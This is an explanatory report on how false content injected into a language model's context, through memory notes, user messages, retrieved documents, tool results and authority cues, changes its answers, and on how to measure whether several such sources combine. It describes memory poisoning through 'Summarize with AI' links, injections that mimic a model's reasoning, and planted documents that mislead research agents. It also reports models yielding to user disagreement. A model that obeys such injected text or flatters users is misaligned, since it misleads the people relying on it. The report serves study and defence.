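# How several injected errors combine to change a language model's answer

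## What an injected error is and how it reaches an answer

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that answers a question by continuing the text it is given. That text usually contains far more than the question. An assistant built on the model may add notes from past conversations, web pages, the output of other programs and messages from other AI systems. If some of this material is false, the model can give a wrong answer to a question it would answer correctly without the added material. Several pieces can be false at the same time, and their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

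Asked for the capital of Australia with no other context, the model answers Canberra. Suppose the assistant's memory also contains the note "the capital of Australia is Sydney", and the user adds that a geography professor thinks so too. The question is the same, but the context now includes two false pieces of text that support Sydney.

Sakib and Das (2026), in *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, use the Sydney note to illustrate an experiment on four models. They planted false notes in the memory of an agent (an LLM that can call tools and work through several steps) and then asked it unaltered multiple-choice questions on machine learning, cybersecurity and networking. About 8% of 1,064 answers changed. GPT-5.4 mini changed at most 0.91% of its answers in any subject, while the small open model Phi3-14B changed between 17% and 34%. In a separate test, they put misleading feedback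 favouring option C into the prompt, and the share of C answers rose by 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on model and subject. These results can't be used to predict the combined effect of a false note and misleading feedback, because the first test counts every change of answer, the second counts only moves towards C, and Sakib and Das report no run with both.

The note and the professor's supposed opinion are both *injected sources of error*, meaning false or misleading content that the model reads while answering, whoever put it there. Sydney is the *target answer*, the wrong answer that the injected content favours. The *clean condition* is the same question without any injected content, and is the baseline. The *adoption rate* is the share of trials in which the model gives the target answer. A *cue* is any piece of text that favours one answer, with or without a reason. For example,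 one hint in *Lie to Me* (2026) attributes the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, and another just places it in metadata laid out like an answer key.

An injected error does not have to come from an attacker. In one run in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 kept its own library of problem-solving strategies over 200 tasks and revised it based on its successes and failures. The experimenters expected the failures to help it remove bad entries, but the model turned patterns from its failed code into new ones. Two of the five strategies left at the end paraphrased the same fictional rule, so someone counting sources of error would count two, although both came from one mistake.

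### Six channels and one context window

A *channel* is the route by which content reaches the model. There are six to keep track of.

| Channel | Who can write to it | How long the text lasts | Must a system store and retrieve it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message | The user, and anyone whose text the user pastes in or whose link pre-fills the prompt | The conversation | No |
| Stored memory | The user, the assistant itself and, indirectly, anyone whose text the assistant reads | Across sessions, until someone deletes it | Yes |
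| Retrieved document | Anyone who can publish or edit in the collection searched | As long as the document stays in the collection | Yes |
| Tool result | Anyone who controls the data that the tool returns, such as the sender of an email | The task | No |
| Earlier turn | The user, the model, or a developer who supplies the history | The conversation | No |
| Another agent | That agent, and whoever influenced it | The task, or longer if it writes to memory | Only if it goes through memory |

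All six end in the model's *context window*, the text it can take into account when it produces its next words. In an agent, according to *AgentSys* (2026), the context window holds the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request and the full record of earlier reasoning, actions and results, and each step adds more. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's next action as a random draw from f(action | prompt, trajectory, memory), where f is the model and the trajectory is the record of earlier actions and what came back from them. This probability distribution depends on all three inputs together and doesn't assign the memory a separate share of the outcome, so finding the influence of a single source takes an experiment.

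The application labels the parts. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, every message has a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The software then converts the messages into tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model processes them. These roles don't distinguish all six channels. The user role also covers data that the application supplies, so a retrieved document can have the same label as the question. Developers can also send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, so an earlier turn may be false from the start.

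The model probably does not keep these labels apart internally. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activations, which role it assigns to a piece of text. In a case study on the open model gpt-oss-20b, the classifiers gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, both under their correct labels and when the whole conversation was relabelled as user input. Style therefore seems to matter more than the label. However, this evidence is about roles and does not settle whether a false fact has the same influence in a memory note as in a tool result.

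Channels are hard to compare directly. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) places the same wrong number either in the user's message, as a hint, or in an earlier assistant turn. Because the wording and placement differ along with the channel, the paper warns against using the two drops in accuracy to measure whom the model trusts more. A fair comparison would need the same sentence in both places.

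Who can write to a channel depends on the deployment. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) classes tools that read emails and attachments as untrusted because third parties can write what those tools return, even though it comes through the user's own mail program. Memory is also more open than it appears. *MemLineage* (2026) allows for entries from the user, the agent, and any tool or upstream agent with permission to write. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources of remembered context.

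Injected errors also vary in how long they last. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) points out that content an agent retrieves can stay in its context over many steps and influence later decisions. In a very long conversation, the application may cut older parts of the history to fit the context window. A saved memory outlasts both retrieved content and conversation history. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memory saved from it.

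A hint in the prompt reaches the model directly, but a false memory entry must first be written, remain in storage, and be among the few entries that a search step selects for the next prompt. Similarly, in *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search step picks the passages from a collection that best match the question and inserts them into the prompt, so a false passage can affect the answer only if the search selects it. When a test finds no effect, either the false content reached the model without changing its answer, or it never reached the model.

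### False facts, injected instructions and errors from training

An injected source can make a claim ("the capital is Sydney") or give a command ("answer Sydney"). Much of the security literature concerns commands. *Prompt injection* usually means a command hidden in material that the model should treat as data. Developers have worked hard to prevent it. OpenAI trains models to rank instructions by how trusted their source is, and under its *Model Spec*, tool output and quoted text have no authority to give instructions. Such training appears to help against familiar attacks. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary injected command in a web page, it succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on all but one of the models they tested, and in 26% on that one. A version that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded in 56 to 70% of attempts.

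A model can ignore hidden commands and still accept false facts. An assistant that looks up a train time has to use the time it finds, and a false time arrives by the same legitimate route as a true one. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that a fabricated fact can enter an agent's memory without any command attached, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions won't catch it. A low success rate for hidden commands is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist false information.

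Some errors fall between a plain factual claim and an order from outside. In an example from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory has come to link the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. Given an arithmetic problem whose answer is 61, the agent works out 61, then doubles it and answers 122. The error here is a faulty procedure stored in memory. The example also shows that a model can work out the right answer and still give a wrong one.

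Errors in training data, unlike injected errors, change the model's *prior*, its probabilities over the answers before it reads any injected content. They are therefore present in the clean condition too, and deleting text from the context does not remove them. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) examines models after further training on false statements about capitals. With nothing false in the prompt, one of them, a Gemma model, gave the false capital on 11 of 12 questions, while the original model never did.

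The distinction between an intact model and corrupted input goes back to the first formal account of prompt injection, *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023). In that account, a *target task* consists of an instruction and some data. An attacker who can alter only the data tries to make the application carry out a different *injected task*. For example, a job applicant might add text to a résumé so that the screening software approves it regardless of what else it contains.

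Their "combined attack" joins three devices of wording inside one document, so it involves only one source and one channel, despite what the name may suggest. On GPT-4, the injected task alone reached an average success score of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding any one device raised the score to between 0.65 and 0.70, and adding all three raised it to about 0.75. GPT-4 scored only about 0.76 on average when it received the injected tasks openly, so there was almost no room for a larger joint effect. The models are long out of date, and Siu and colleagues have since objected to the definition because a command inside data can be legitimate, for instance when the user wrote it. They count an indirect injection as an attack only if the agent follows an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

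### Memory poisoning on the open web

Companies already try to place content in the memories of other people's assistants. In February 2026 Microsoft published a 60-day review of AI-related links in email traffic. Its security researchers found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, designed to leave a lasting entry in an assistant's memory, typically one naming the company as a trusted source. The prompts were contained in "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links, and clicking one entered the prompt as the user's message. All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves, in fields that included health and finance.

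This is good evidence that attempts occur, but much weaker evidence that they change answers. Microsoft did not measure how many later answers changed. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own Copilot. Its most striking example, in which a finance chief commits millions to a vendor recommended by a poisoned assistant, is explicitly hypothetical.

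The text starts on a web page, passes through the user message and ends up in memory, where a later session reads it. These are the stages of *memory poisoning*, which means getting false content into an assistant's persistent store. Along the way, a command to remember something becomes what looks like an established fact. An entry that calls a website trustworthy doesn't answer any particular question, so the attack also depends on the assistant reading something from that site. Microsoft warns that the trust may then extend to unvetted user comments there.

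### Probability, odds and log-odds

Log-odds give a scale for measuring how far a source moved an answer and whether the effects of two sources add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Canberra and Sydney are the only possible answers and that the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.10 in the clean condition. The *odds* of Sydney are its probability divided by Canberra's, 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9. The *log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds, which with natural logarithms is ln(1/9), or about −2.20. Log-odds of zero mean that both answers are equally likely.

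If the false memory note multiplies the odds by four, they become 4 to 9. The probability of Sydney rises to 4/13, or about 0.31, and the log-odds rise by ln 4, about 1.39, to −0.81. The same fourfold change would raise a probability of 0.50 by 30 percentage points, to 0.80, but a probability of 0.01 only to about 0.04. The log-odds rise by the same amount in all three cases, although in percentage points the note's effect looks strong on an uncertain question and weak on an easy one.

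If the professor's opinion is added and also multiplies the odds by four, the odds become 16 to 9, and the probability of Sydney rises to 0.64. Each source adds 1.39 to the log-odds, so the two are *additive* on that scale, meaning that their joint shift equals the sum of their separate shifts. In percentage points, each source alone adds 21 but the two together add 54, so they seem to reinforce each other. Experiments would have to test whether real sources combine this neatly, but anyone claiming that two errors reinforce each other needs to specify the scale.

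Counting only wrong answers can mislead even more. If the model always gives its more probable answer, it answers Canberra after either the note or the professor alone, and switches to Sydney only when both are present. Tested alone, each source would produce no wrong answers, even though each quadrupled the odds of Sydney.

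## Measuring the effect of a single source

To judge whether two sources reinforce each other, an experimenter first has to know what each does alone. Suppose a model gives the target answer on 10% of questions in the clean condition, on 30% when its memory contains a false note, and on 25% when the user cites a professor. If the two effects add in percentage points, the rate with both sources should be 10 + 20 + 15 = 45%. Someone who skips the clean run and adds 30 to 25 will expect 55%, which counts the clean 10% twice, and will wrongly conclude from a result of 45% that the sources weaken each other.

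### Running the same questions with and without the cue

The basic experiment is to ask the model the same questions with and without the cue and compare how often it gives the target answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, did this with 2,116 multiple-choice questions and a sentence attributing a wrong option to a domain expert. Without the sentence, three small open models chose that option about 22% of the time, and models tend to favour early options regardless of the cue. With the sentence, they chose it almost nine times in ten, an increase of 64 to 68 percentage points. Without the baseline run, the sentence would have seemed responsible for all of those answers.

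The target answer for each question has to stay the same in every condition, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) drew one wrong option at random for each question and used it in all seven misleading conditions. If "an expert" then changes more answers than "a student", the difference can't be due to the expert backing a more plausible option.

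A cue also adds text, and extra text can change answers whatever its content. The usual control is a neutral sentence of similar length in the same place. As a control, Ravikiran and Vohra told the model that the question came from an evaluation set, and accuracy hardly changed (49.9%, compared with 49.2% with no added sentence).

In a conversation, the control is to ask again without the false claim. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with and without the user's disagreement with the model's answer. They ran about 760,000 replays on eleven frontier models. In one setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 26% of its answers even when the disagreement was deleted. A study without this control would have attributed all of those changes to the user's disagreement.

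A false tool result can be measured against two baselines, a correct result and no result. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) uses both, comparing agents that receive correct evidence, misleading evidence or none, with the same prompt and sequence of steps. It found that persistent misleading evidence could leave an agent worse off than no evidence. A comparison with correct results alone can't show this, because it mixes the harm of the false result with the loss of a useful one.

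Finally, each condition needs repeated samples, because a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) took 444 questions that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had answered correctly once and asked them again with nothing added. The new answers were wrong 20.5% of the time and matched the preselected target 5.2% of the time. So even if a fifth of this model's correct answers became wrong after a cue was added, the cue might have had no effect.

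*Would this change your answer?* (2026) samples each question ten times with the cue and ten times without it. It counts a cue as effective if the rate of the favoured answer rises by at least 50 points, and as ineffective if the rate changes by at most 15. It discards the cases in between, which is reasonable because the difference between two rates based on ten samples each has a standard error of up to 22 points. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) addresses sampling noise by running every baseline twice. The gap between the two baselines gives the drift to expect without a cue, which can be compared with the average shifts of 12 to 18 points that a single sentence produced.

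The choice of questions matters as much as the number of samples. Huang and Zhang asked models for moral verdicts on 240 short scenarios and found that a mildly worded opposing opinion moved them about 40 points more on scenarios where their repeated answers were split than on those where they always agreed. Claude Sonnet 5 shifted by 25.5 points overall and by 92 points on its ten most divided scenarios. If an experimenter measures one cue on hard questions and a pair of cues on easy ones, any difference in effect could come from the questions rather than the cues.

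### Four measures on the same answers

The table below contains invented results for 100 questions. The rows group the questions by the model's clean answer, and the columns group them by its answer with a cue.

| Clean answer | Correct with cue | Target with cue | Other wrong answer with cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 14 | 4 | 70 |
| Target | 1 | 11 | 0 | 12 |
| Other wrong answer | 1 | 5 | 12 | 18 |
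| Total | 54 | 30 | 16 | 100 |

Four measures are in common use, and they give four different numbers here.

- *Accuracy loss* = P(correct | clean) − P(correct | cue) = 70% − 54% = 16 points.
- *Raw adoption rate* = P(target | cue) = 30%.
- *Neutral-conditioned adoption rate* = (questions correct when clean and on target with the cue) / (questions correct when clean) = 14/70 = 20%.
- *Uptake* = P(target | cue) − P(target | clean) = 30% − 12% = 18 points.

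The raw rate overstates the effect because the model had already given 11 of the 30 target answers without the cue. Uptake corrects for this by subtracting the clean rate. The neutral-conditioned rate, which Ravikiran and Vohra introduced, leaves out every question that the model got wrong in the clean run. This excludes five answers that the cue changed from another wrong option to the target, which didn't affect accuracy. Accuracy loss includes answers that changed to a wrong option the cue didn't suggest.

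In Ravikiran and Vohra's results, GPT-5.4 has a raw adoption rate of 21.4% and a neutral-conditioned rate of 10.1%, while Qwen3-32B has rates of 47.0% and 27.5%. GPT-5.4 answered only 46% of the questions correctly in the clean run, so its raw rate depends heavily on the other 54%. The published rates imply that it chose the target on about 31% of those. The cue probably caused some of these answers, and others would have occurred anyway, but Ravikiran and Vohra don't report how often the model chose the target without the cue, so the two groups can't be separated.

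The neutral-conditioned rate is suitable for testing whether a cue can overturn a correct answer, but uptake is safer for testing combinations. A model that answers correctly once may switch to the target answer on the next run without any cue, as the 5.2% in the medical study shows. Every neutral-conditioned rate includes this drift, so adding two of them counts it twice.

### Experts, majorities and stated reliability

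Ravikiran and Vohra tested four models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Each question appeared in eleven versions, which gave 220,000 answers. The misleading versions added one sentence that attributed a wrong answer to a subject expert, most people, another AI assistant, a student, or a source with a stated record of accuracy.

The expert sentence overturned 41.1% of correct answers and the majority sentence 12.5%. Expert opinion was the strongest of the four attributions for every model, with rates ranging from 17.0% for GPT-5.4 to 66.0% for Gemma-4-31B. The order of the other three varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed another AI assistant in only 1.3% of cases, while Qwen followed a student almost as often as an expert.

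The models also differed in how they used a stated track record. As the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%, Gemma's rate rose from 1.3% to 8.8% to 58.6%, while Qwen's stayed between 26% and 28%.

The gap between expert and majority is large enough that most objections don't undermine it, but the small rates are less certain. Each attribution had only one wording, and the student "guessed" where the others "chose". Each model answered each version once, with extended reasoning switched off where possible. Ravikiran and Vohra also did not report how often the neutral sentence moved a correct answer to the target, so a rate of 1% or 2% may be indistinguishable from chance. Following an expert is also not necessarily a mistake. When the expert was right, accuracy reached 84.9%, so resistance to false claims has to be weighed against acceptance of true ones.

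### The same assertion from a guideline and from a patient

Linzmayer and Elhadad used 8,627 medical questions to compare a fabricated clinical claim with a bare statement of the answer, both supporting the same wrong option. The table shows how often each model chose this target option, in percent, and the uptake in percentage points.

| Model | Clean | Fabricated evidence | Bare answer | Uptake, evidence | Uptake, bare answer |
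|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 12.0 | 62.8 | 73.4 | 50.8 | 61.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1 | 42.6 | 62.3 | 34.5 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2 | 21.5 | 48.6 | 16.3 | 43.4 |

The bare answer influenced all three models more than the invented evidence did, even though it came with no supporting reason. It also appeared less often in their visible responses. A fabricated claim about a diagnostic threshold, for example, only helps the wrong option if the model accepts it and draws the intended conclusion. A model with good medical knowledge can also reject such a specific claim, which may be why the gap in influence is widest for GPT-5.4.

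The attribution mattered even more. The bare answer moved GPT-5.4 by 71 points when it was attributed to an authority such as a clinical guideline, 53 points with no source named, and 4 points when it was attributed to the patient. The other two models also discounted patients sharply. The benchmark gives each question only one attribution, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain all 67 points between authority and patient. It is also sensible to discount a patient's opinion about the answer to an exam question.

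However, the effect of an authority cue varies between experiments. GPT-5.4 followed the expert in 17.0% of cases in Ravikiran and Vohra's test and moved by 71 points here. The two experiments used different questions, measures and wording. "A subject expert chose option X" reports somebody's choice, whereas a guideline that "states that the correct answer is" X leaves little room for doubt. Anyone who wants to combine an authority cue with a second source will have to measure that exact cue again on their own questions.

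### Authority and style in research reports

A deep-research agent runs many searches and writes a long report, so a false document has to pass through more steps before it can affect the conclusion. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a specific false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks. One was that a chemistry program had a feature it does not have. They then generated documents supporting each conclusion and added them to the search results of their own test systems, two open-source agents each paired with three models.

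A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it merely mentioned or refuted it. None of the reports adopted the conclusion without planted documents, and 54.7% did with one planted document. Because the adoption rate without planted documents was zero, raw adoption and uptake are the same here.

To compare kinds of source, Zhu and colleagues used up to three documents per task and kept the false conclusion the same. When documents in the style of a research paper named a prestigious institution, 61.0% of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 57.7% for a middling institution and 46.2% for an obscure one. When other kinds of document named a prestigious institution, the adoption rate was 53.0% for blog posts, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts.

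Zhu and colleagues conclude that looking like a paper is a stronger cue than institutional authority. The numbers are consistent with this, but a paper also contains more detail than a short post, which may make it easier for the agents to find or quote. The comparison of institutions is less affected by such differences, because the instructions for generating the documents required equal writing quality at every level. Authority had a much larger effect on Google's Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as local files, with 54% for prestigious institutions, 46% for middling ones and 8% for obscure ones.

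The study also measures separately how often an agent retrieves a planted document and how often it then adopts the document's false conclusion. Multiplying these two rates gives the overall adoption rate. With the model Intern-S1-Pro, the agent DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 76% of tasks and the agent WebThinker in 55%. Most of this gap came from retrieval. DeerFlow retrieved a planted document in 94% of tasks and WebThinker in 72%, but once they had one, they adopted its conclusion at similar rates (81% and 76%). With Qwen3.5-397B, both agents nearly always retrieved a planted document, and the gap came from how often they then adopted its conclusion.

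Timing had the largest effect. Documents that arrived with the first search led to adoption in 40.5% of reports, compared with 85.5% for documents that arrived just before the agent wrote its report. If two sources enter a workflow at different points, the effect of each should be measured separately at the point where it enters.

### Whether a tool result outweighs plain text

Models often accept false tool results. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports tests in which 14 models received corrupted output from web search, a code executor and a helper model. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the false results from each tool, and 68.0% of those from web search, often when they had answered correctly without tools. The tests leave open whether the same words would influence the models as much if they appeared elsewhere in the prompt.

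In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5 was more likely to repeat an error from a tool result than from an earlier assistant message. The model had to look up the colour code of an invented item and could answer with one of three codes or abstain. In an exploratory study, it gave the planted wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool result contained it, in none of 22 usable trials when an earlier assistant message did, and in none of 24 when no message did. Bronder then preregistered the hypothesis and analysis for a replication, in which the model gave the wrong code in 7 of 24 trials with the tool result and 0 of 24 with the assistant message (p = 0.0047).

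Tool results may have outweighed text in these trials because only the tool record came with an explicit request to retrieve it, although the instructions described both recalled records and assistant statements as available context. Bronder's next preregistered study removed that difference by having the user announce two records, one from a tool and one in plain text, both of which appeared in the final message. The model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in 60 of 60 when the plain text did.

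The tool result therefore had no detectable advantage once the user had asked for both records. Bronder attributes the earlier gap to the whole arrangement of messages, not to the tool channel. The experiment tested one model on one artificial task, and the model could not have known that the planted code was wrong, so following it was reasonable. Still, the result is evidence that differences in relevance to the request, like differences in wording and placement, make channels hard to compare.

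Other experiments separate some of these differences. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) describes a test that places the same paragraph at the end of the system message, the top of the user's message or the end of the user's message. The first two places are next to each other, so comparing them isolates the effect of channel. Comparing the two places within the user's message isolates the effect of position, which was larger. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) controls for format by structuring text in the user's message like a retrieved memory and comparing it with an identical summary from a tool.

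In Bronder's results, the adoption rate for the tool result fell from 14 of 24 to 7 of 24 within four days, with the same model name and settings. The drop may be due to chance, since two reasonable tests give p = 0.080 and p = 0.021, or to a change on the provider's side. All conditions should run side by side, because someone who measures single sources one week and their combination the next could mistake such a shift for an interaction.

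### Mistakes that spoil a combination test

Leaving out filler distorts the measurement more with two sources than with one, because two change the prompt more. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) has an example, although its experiment edits cues already in the question. On 91 questions that a model had got wrong, neutralising two keywords, one favouring the wrong answer and one favouring the right answer, lowered the probability of the right answer from 37.9% to 25.9%. Neutralising random words of the same length in similar positions lowered it to 27.7%, so the keywords themselves account for only about 2 of the 12 points lost. By the same logic, a test of two added cues needs filler in place of whichever cue is absent, so that every version of the prompt has the same length and layout.

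Invalid responses distort comparisons when some conditions produce more of them than others. In Ravikiran and Vohra's test, 11.0% of Claude's responses to the four attributions contained no usable answer, and none of GPT-5.4's did. In the medical study, the small DeepSeek model failed to give a readable answer in 6.4% of cases with the false bare answer and in 3.0% with the false evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that two cues together lead to 40 target answers and 20 refusals in 100 trials. Dropping the refusals raises the adoption rate from 40% to 50%, and the extra 10 points look like reinforcement between the cues. To address this problem, Bronder recalculates the result with every unusable trial counted against the hypothesis. The exploratory study had two such trials, and this worst-case count reduced the difference from 14 in 24 to 12 in 24.

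When one cue is very strong, a second can add little to the measured rate. If the clean rate is 10% and one cue alone raises it to 95%, a second cue can add at most 5 points, however strong it is alone. The pair will look sub-additive in percentage points for purely arithmetical reasons. Log-odds have no upper limit, but they don't solve the problem for a result like Bronder's 60 out of 60, where the estimated odds are infinite. A baseline at the limit causes a similar problem. In one part of *Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges* (2026), a judge model's clean scores were all exactly 1, so a cue could only lower them.

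Experimenters often choose the strongest cue, as Eftekharizadeh did after piloting several, because it makes a single effect easy to detect. A moderate cue is better for testing combinations. Lowering the source's stated reliability is one way to weaken a cue for Gemma, but it would not work for Qwen, which followed a source that was right 20% of the time as readily as one that was right 90%.

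## Testing whether two sources add up

To test whether a hint and a false memory reinforce each other, an experimenter has to ask each question in four versions: with neither source, with only the hint, with only the false memory, and with both. This is the smallest *factorial design*, an experiment that tests every combination of present and absent sources. The table below shows the probability that the model gives the target answer in each version, using invented numbers.

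| | No false memory | False memory |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Hint | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The *interaction* is the observed joint shift minus the sum of the separate shifts. For two sources A and B, this works out as

Interaction = g(A and B) − g(A) − g(B) + g(clean)

where g is the scale on which the experimenter expresses the probabilities. If g leaves them as they are, the interaction here is 0.55 − 0.20 − 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.10. The formula adds the clean value back because both single-source rates include it.

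The formula also compares the effect of one source with and without the other. The hint adds 15 percentage points without the false memory and 25 with it, so the difference is again 10 points. When both sources favour the target answer, a positive interaction means the pair is super-additive on the chosen scale, and a negative one means it is sub-additive.

### Why the verdict depends on the scale

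There are at least three reasonable ways to predict the joint rate from the other three.

- *Adding probabilities.* The hint adds 0.15 to the clean rate and the false memory adds 0.25, so the prediction is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.45.
- *Independent causes.* Each source either makes the model give the target answer or does nothing, regardless of the other. The hint lowers the probability of avoiding the target from 0.95 to 0.80, and the memory lowers it from 0.95 to 0.70. Together they leave 0.95 × (0.80/0.95) × (0.70/0.95) = 0.59, so the prediction is 0.41.
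- *Adding log-odds.* The odds of the target answer are 1/19 in the clean condition, 1/4 with the hint and 3/7 with the false memory. The hint therefore multiplies the odds by 4.75 and the memory by 8.14. Both together give odds of 2.04, or a probability of 0.67.

The observed rate of 0.55 is higher than the first two predictions and lower than the last. The pair is super-additive in probabilities but sub-additive in log-odds, where the interaction is −0.51, so the observed odds are 60% of the predicted odds.

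More data does not resolve this. With 100 independent trials in each condition, the interaction of 0.10 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.16, so it could easily be zero. With 1,000 trials per condition, the interaction is 0.10 ± 0.05 in probabilities and −0.51 ± 0.37 in log-odds. Both results are correct and statistically distinguishable from zero, but they have opposite signs.

The right scale depends on the purpose of the test. Probabilities are better for someone who runs an assistant and wants to know how many extra wrong answers the pair will cause. On that scale, it is natural to assume independent causes when each source either reaches the model or doesn't, like a document that a search step may or may not find. Log-odds are better for studying how a model weighs evidence. Independent pieces of evidence add in log-odds under Bayes' rule, and a language model computes the probabilities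 of its next word from scores whose differences are log-odds. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) also provides some empirical support, reporting that adding up many weak cues in log-odds typically explained about three quarters of the variation between prompts.

In this example, a joint rate below 0.41 would be sub-additive on all three scales, and one above 0.67 would be super-additive on all three. A joint rate below 0.30 would be sub-additive on any scale that preserves the order of probabilities, because the hint would then reduce the effect of the false memory despite favouring the same answer on its own.

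Averaging over questions can also make two sources appear to interact when they don't. Suppose each source multiplies the odds of the target answer by four on every question, and their effects on the log-odds add exactly. Half the questions are easy, with a clean probability of 0.001, and the other half have a clean probability of 0.50. The average rates are then 0.25 in the clean condition, 0.40 with either source and 0.48 with both. Log-odds computed from these averages give an interaction of −0.39, although no question has one. An experimenter who uses log-odds should therefore compute them question by question or fit a model that gives each question its own baseline.

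### The trap in Kullback-Leibler divergence

*Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If Q is the model's distribution over the answers in the clean condition and P is its distribution with the sources present, the divergence is

D = Σ P(x) × log₂( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over the possible answers x and the result is in bits. It is zero when nothing changes, and it takes the whole distribution into account, so it may seem a good way to measure influence. However, it does not add up even when the sources do.

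The table applies it to two pairs of sources whose log-odds add exactly. The clean probability of the target answer is 0.05 in both cases, and all other answers count as one alternative.

| Probability with each source alone | Probability with both | Bits for each source alone | Sum | Bits with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.20 and 0.47 | 0.67 | 2.01 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.9999 | 3.82 and 3.82 | 7.65 | 4.32 |

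KL divergence makes the weak pair look strongly super-additive and the strong pair look strongly sub-additive. For small shifts, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in log-odds, so doubling the shift roughly quadruples the divergence. For large shifts, the divergence approaches a maximum of log₂(1/0.05) = 4.32 bits, which it reaches when the model is certain to give the target answer. Each strong source alone already produces most of that maximum.

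KL divergence also ignores direction. If one source raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.80 and another lowers it from 0.50 to 0.20, each produces a divergence of 0.28 bits. If their log-odds shifts add, the two cancel and the joint divergence is zero. The formula then gives an interaction of −0.56 bits, even though the sources add perfectly.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured interactions this way in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, so their finding that user and document claims are sub-additive does not show whether the log-odds add.

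### Three sources and eight conditions

Three sources require eight conditions. These give three pairwise interactions, each computed with the remaining source absent, and one three-way interaction:

Three-way interaction = g(ABC) − g(AB) − g(AC) − g(BC) + g(A) + g(B) + g(C) − g(clean)

The three-way interaction is how much the interaction between A and B changes when C is also present. Suppose each source adds 10 percentage points alone and every pair adds 25, so each pair has an interaction of 5. If all three together add 45 points, the three-way interaction is zero, because the three single effects of 10 and three pairwise interactions of 5 account for the full 45. The total departure from additivity is still 15 points, because the single effects sum to only 30.

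Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) report this total as a "three-way interaction" in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*. They tested ordinary instructions, not injected errors, on 164 programming problems. The prompt could demand an output format (JSON or XML), give the model a persona (a generic or an expert developer), and describe the task as moderately or extremely urgent. Each factor could also be absent, which made 27 conditions. Their formula subtracts the baseline and the three single effects from the joint result, so the total still includes the pairwise interactions. These could be estimated separately from the same data, because the 27 conditions include every pair.

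Their largest interaction was for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency. Adding the single effects to the baseline of 73.8% gives a predicted solve rate of 85.4%, but the model solved 73.2% of the problems, 12.2 points fewer. Adding the effects in log-odds would also have given about 85%, so the choice of scale makes little difference here.

Jadhav and colleagues call this super-additive degradation. In this report's terms, however, the combination is sub-additive, because some of the instructions improved the model's performance when used alone (79.3% with JSON and 82.9% with extreme urgency), but the combination scored almost the same as the baseline. Jadhav and colleagues' term also covers the combination of XML, the expert persona and extreme urgency, which had an interaction of −3.0 points, even though its score of 84.8% equalled the model's best result in any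 condition.

The study found a negative interaction for all eight triple combinations on GPT-4o-mini, but these results are not independent because they share a baseline. The formula counts the baseline twice, so if it happened to be 3 points too low, every interaction would be 6 points too negative. Each condition had one response per problem. The significance tests compare one condition with another, such as extreme urgency alone with the lowest-scoring triple combination (p = 0.004), so they don't test the interaction itself. Combining more instructions also made the prompts longer, and the study used no filler text to separate the effect of length from that of the instructions.

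The average interaction was −7.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and −4.2 for GPT-4o, but slightly positive for both GPT-4.1 models, so a pattern found in one model family may not hold for another. Jadhav and colleagues left the reasoning model o3-mini out of this analysis because single instructions raised its score by 20 to 30 points from a baseline of 59.8%, and adding three such gains would have put the total above 100%.

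### A test with matched fillers and two scales

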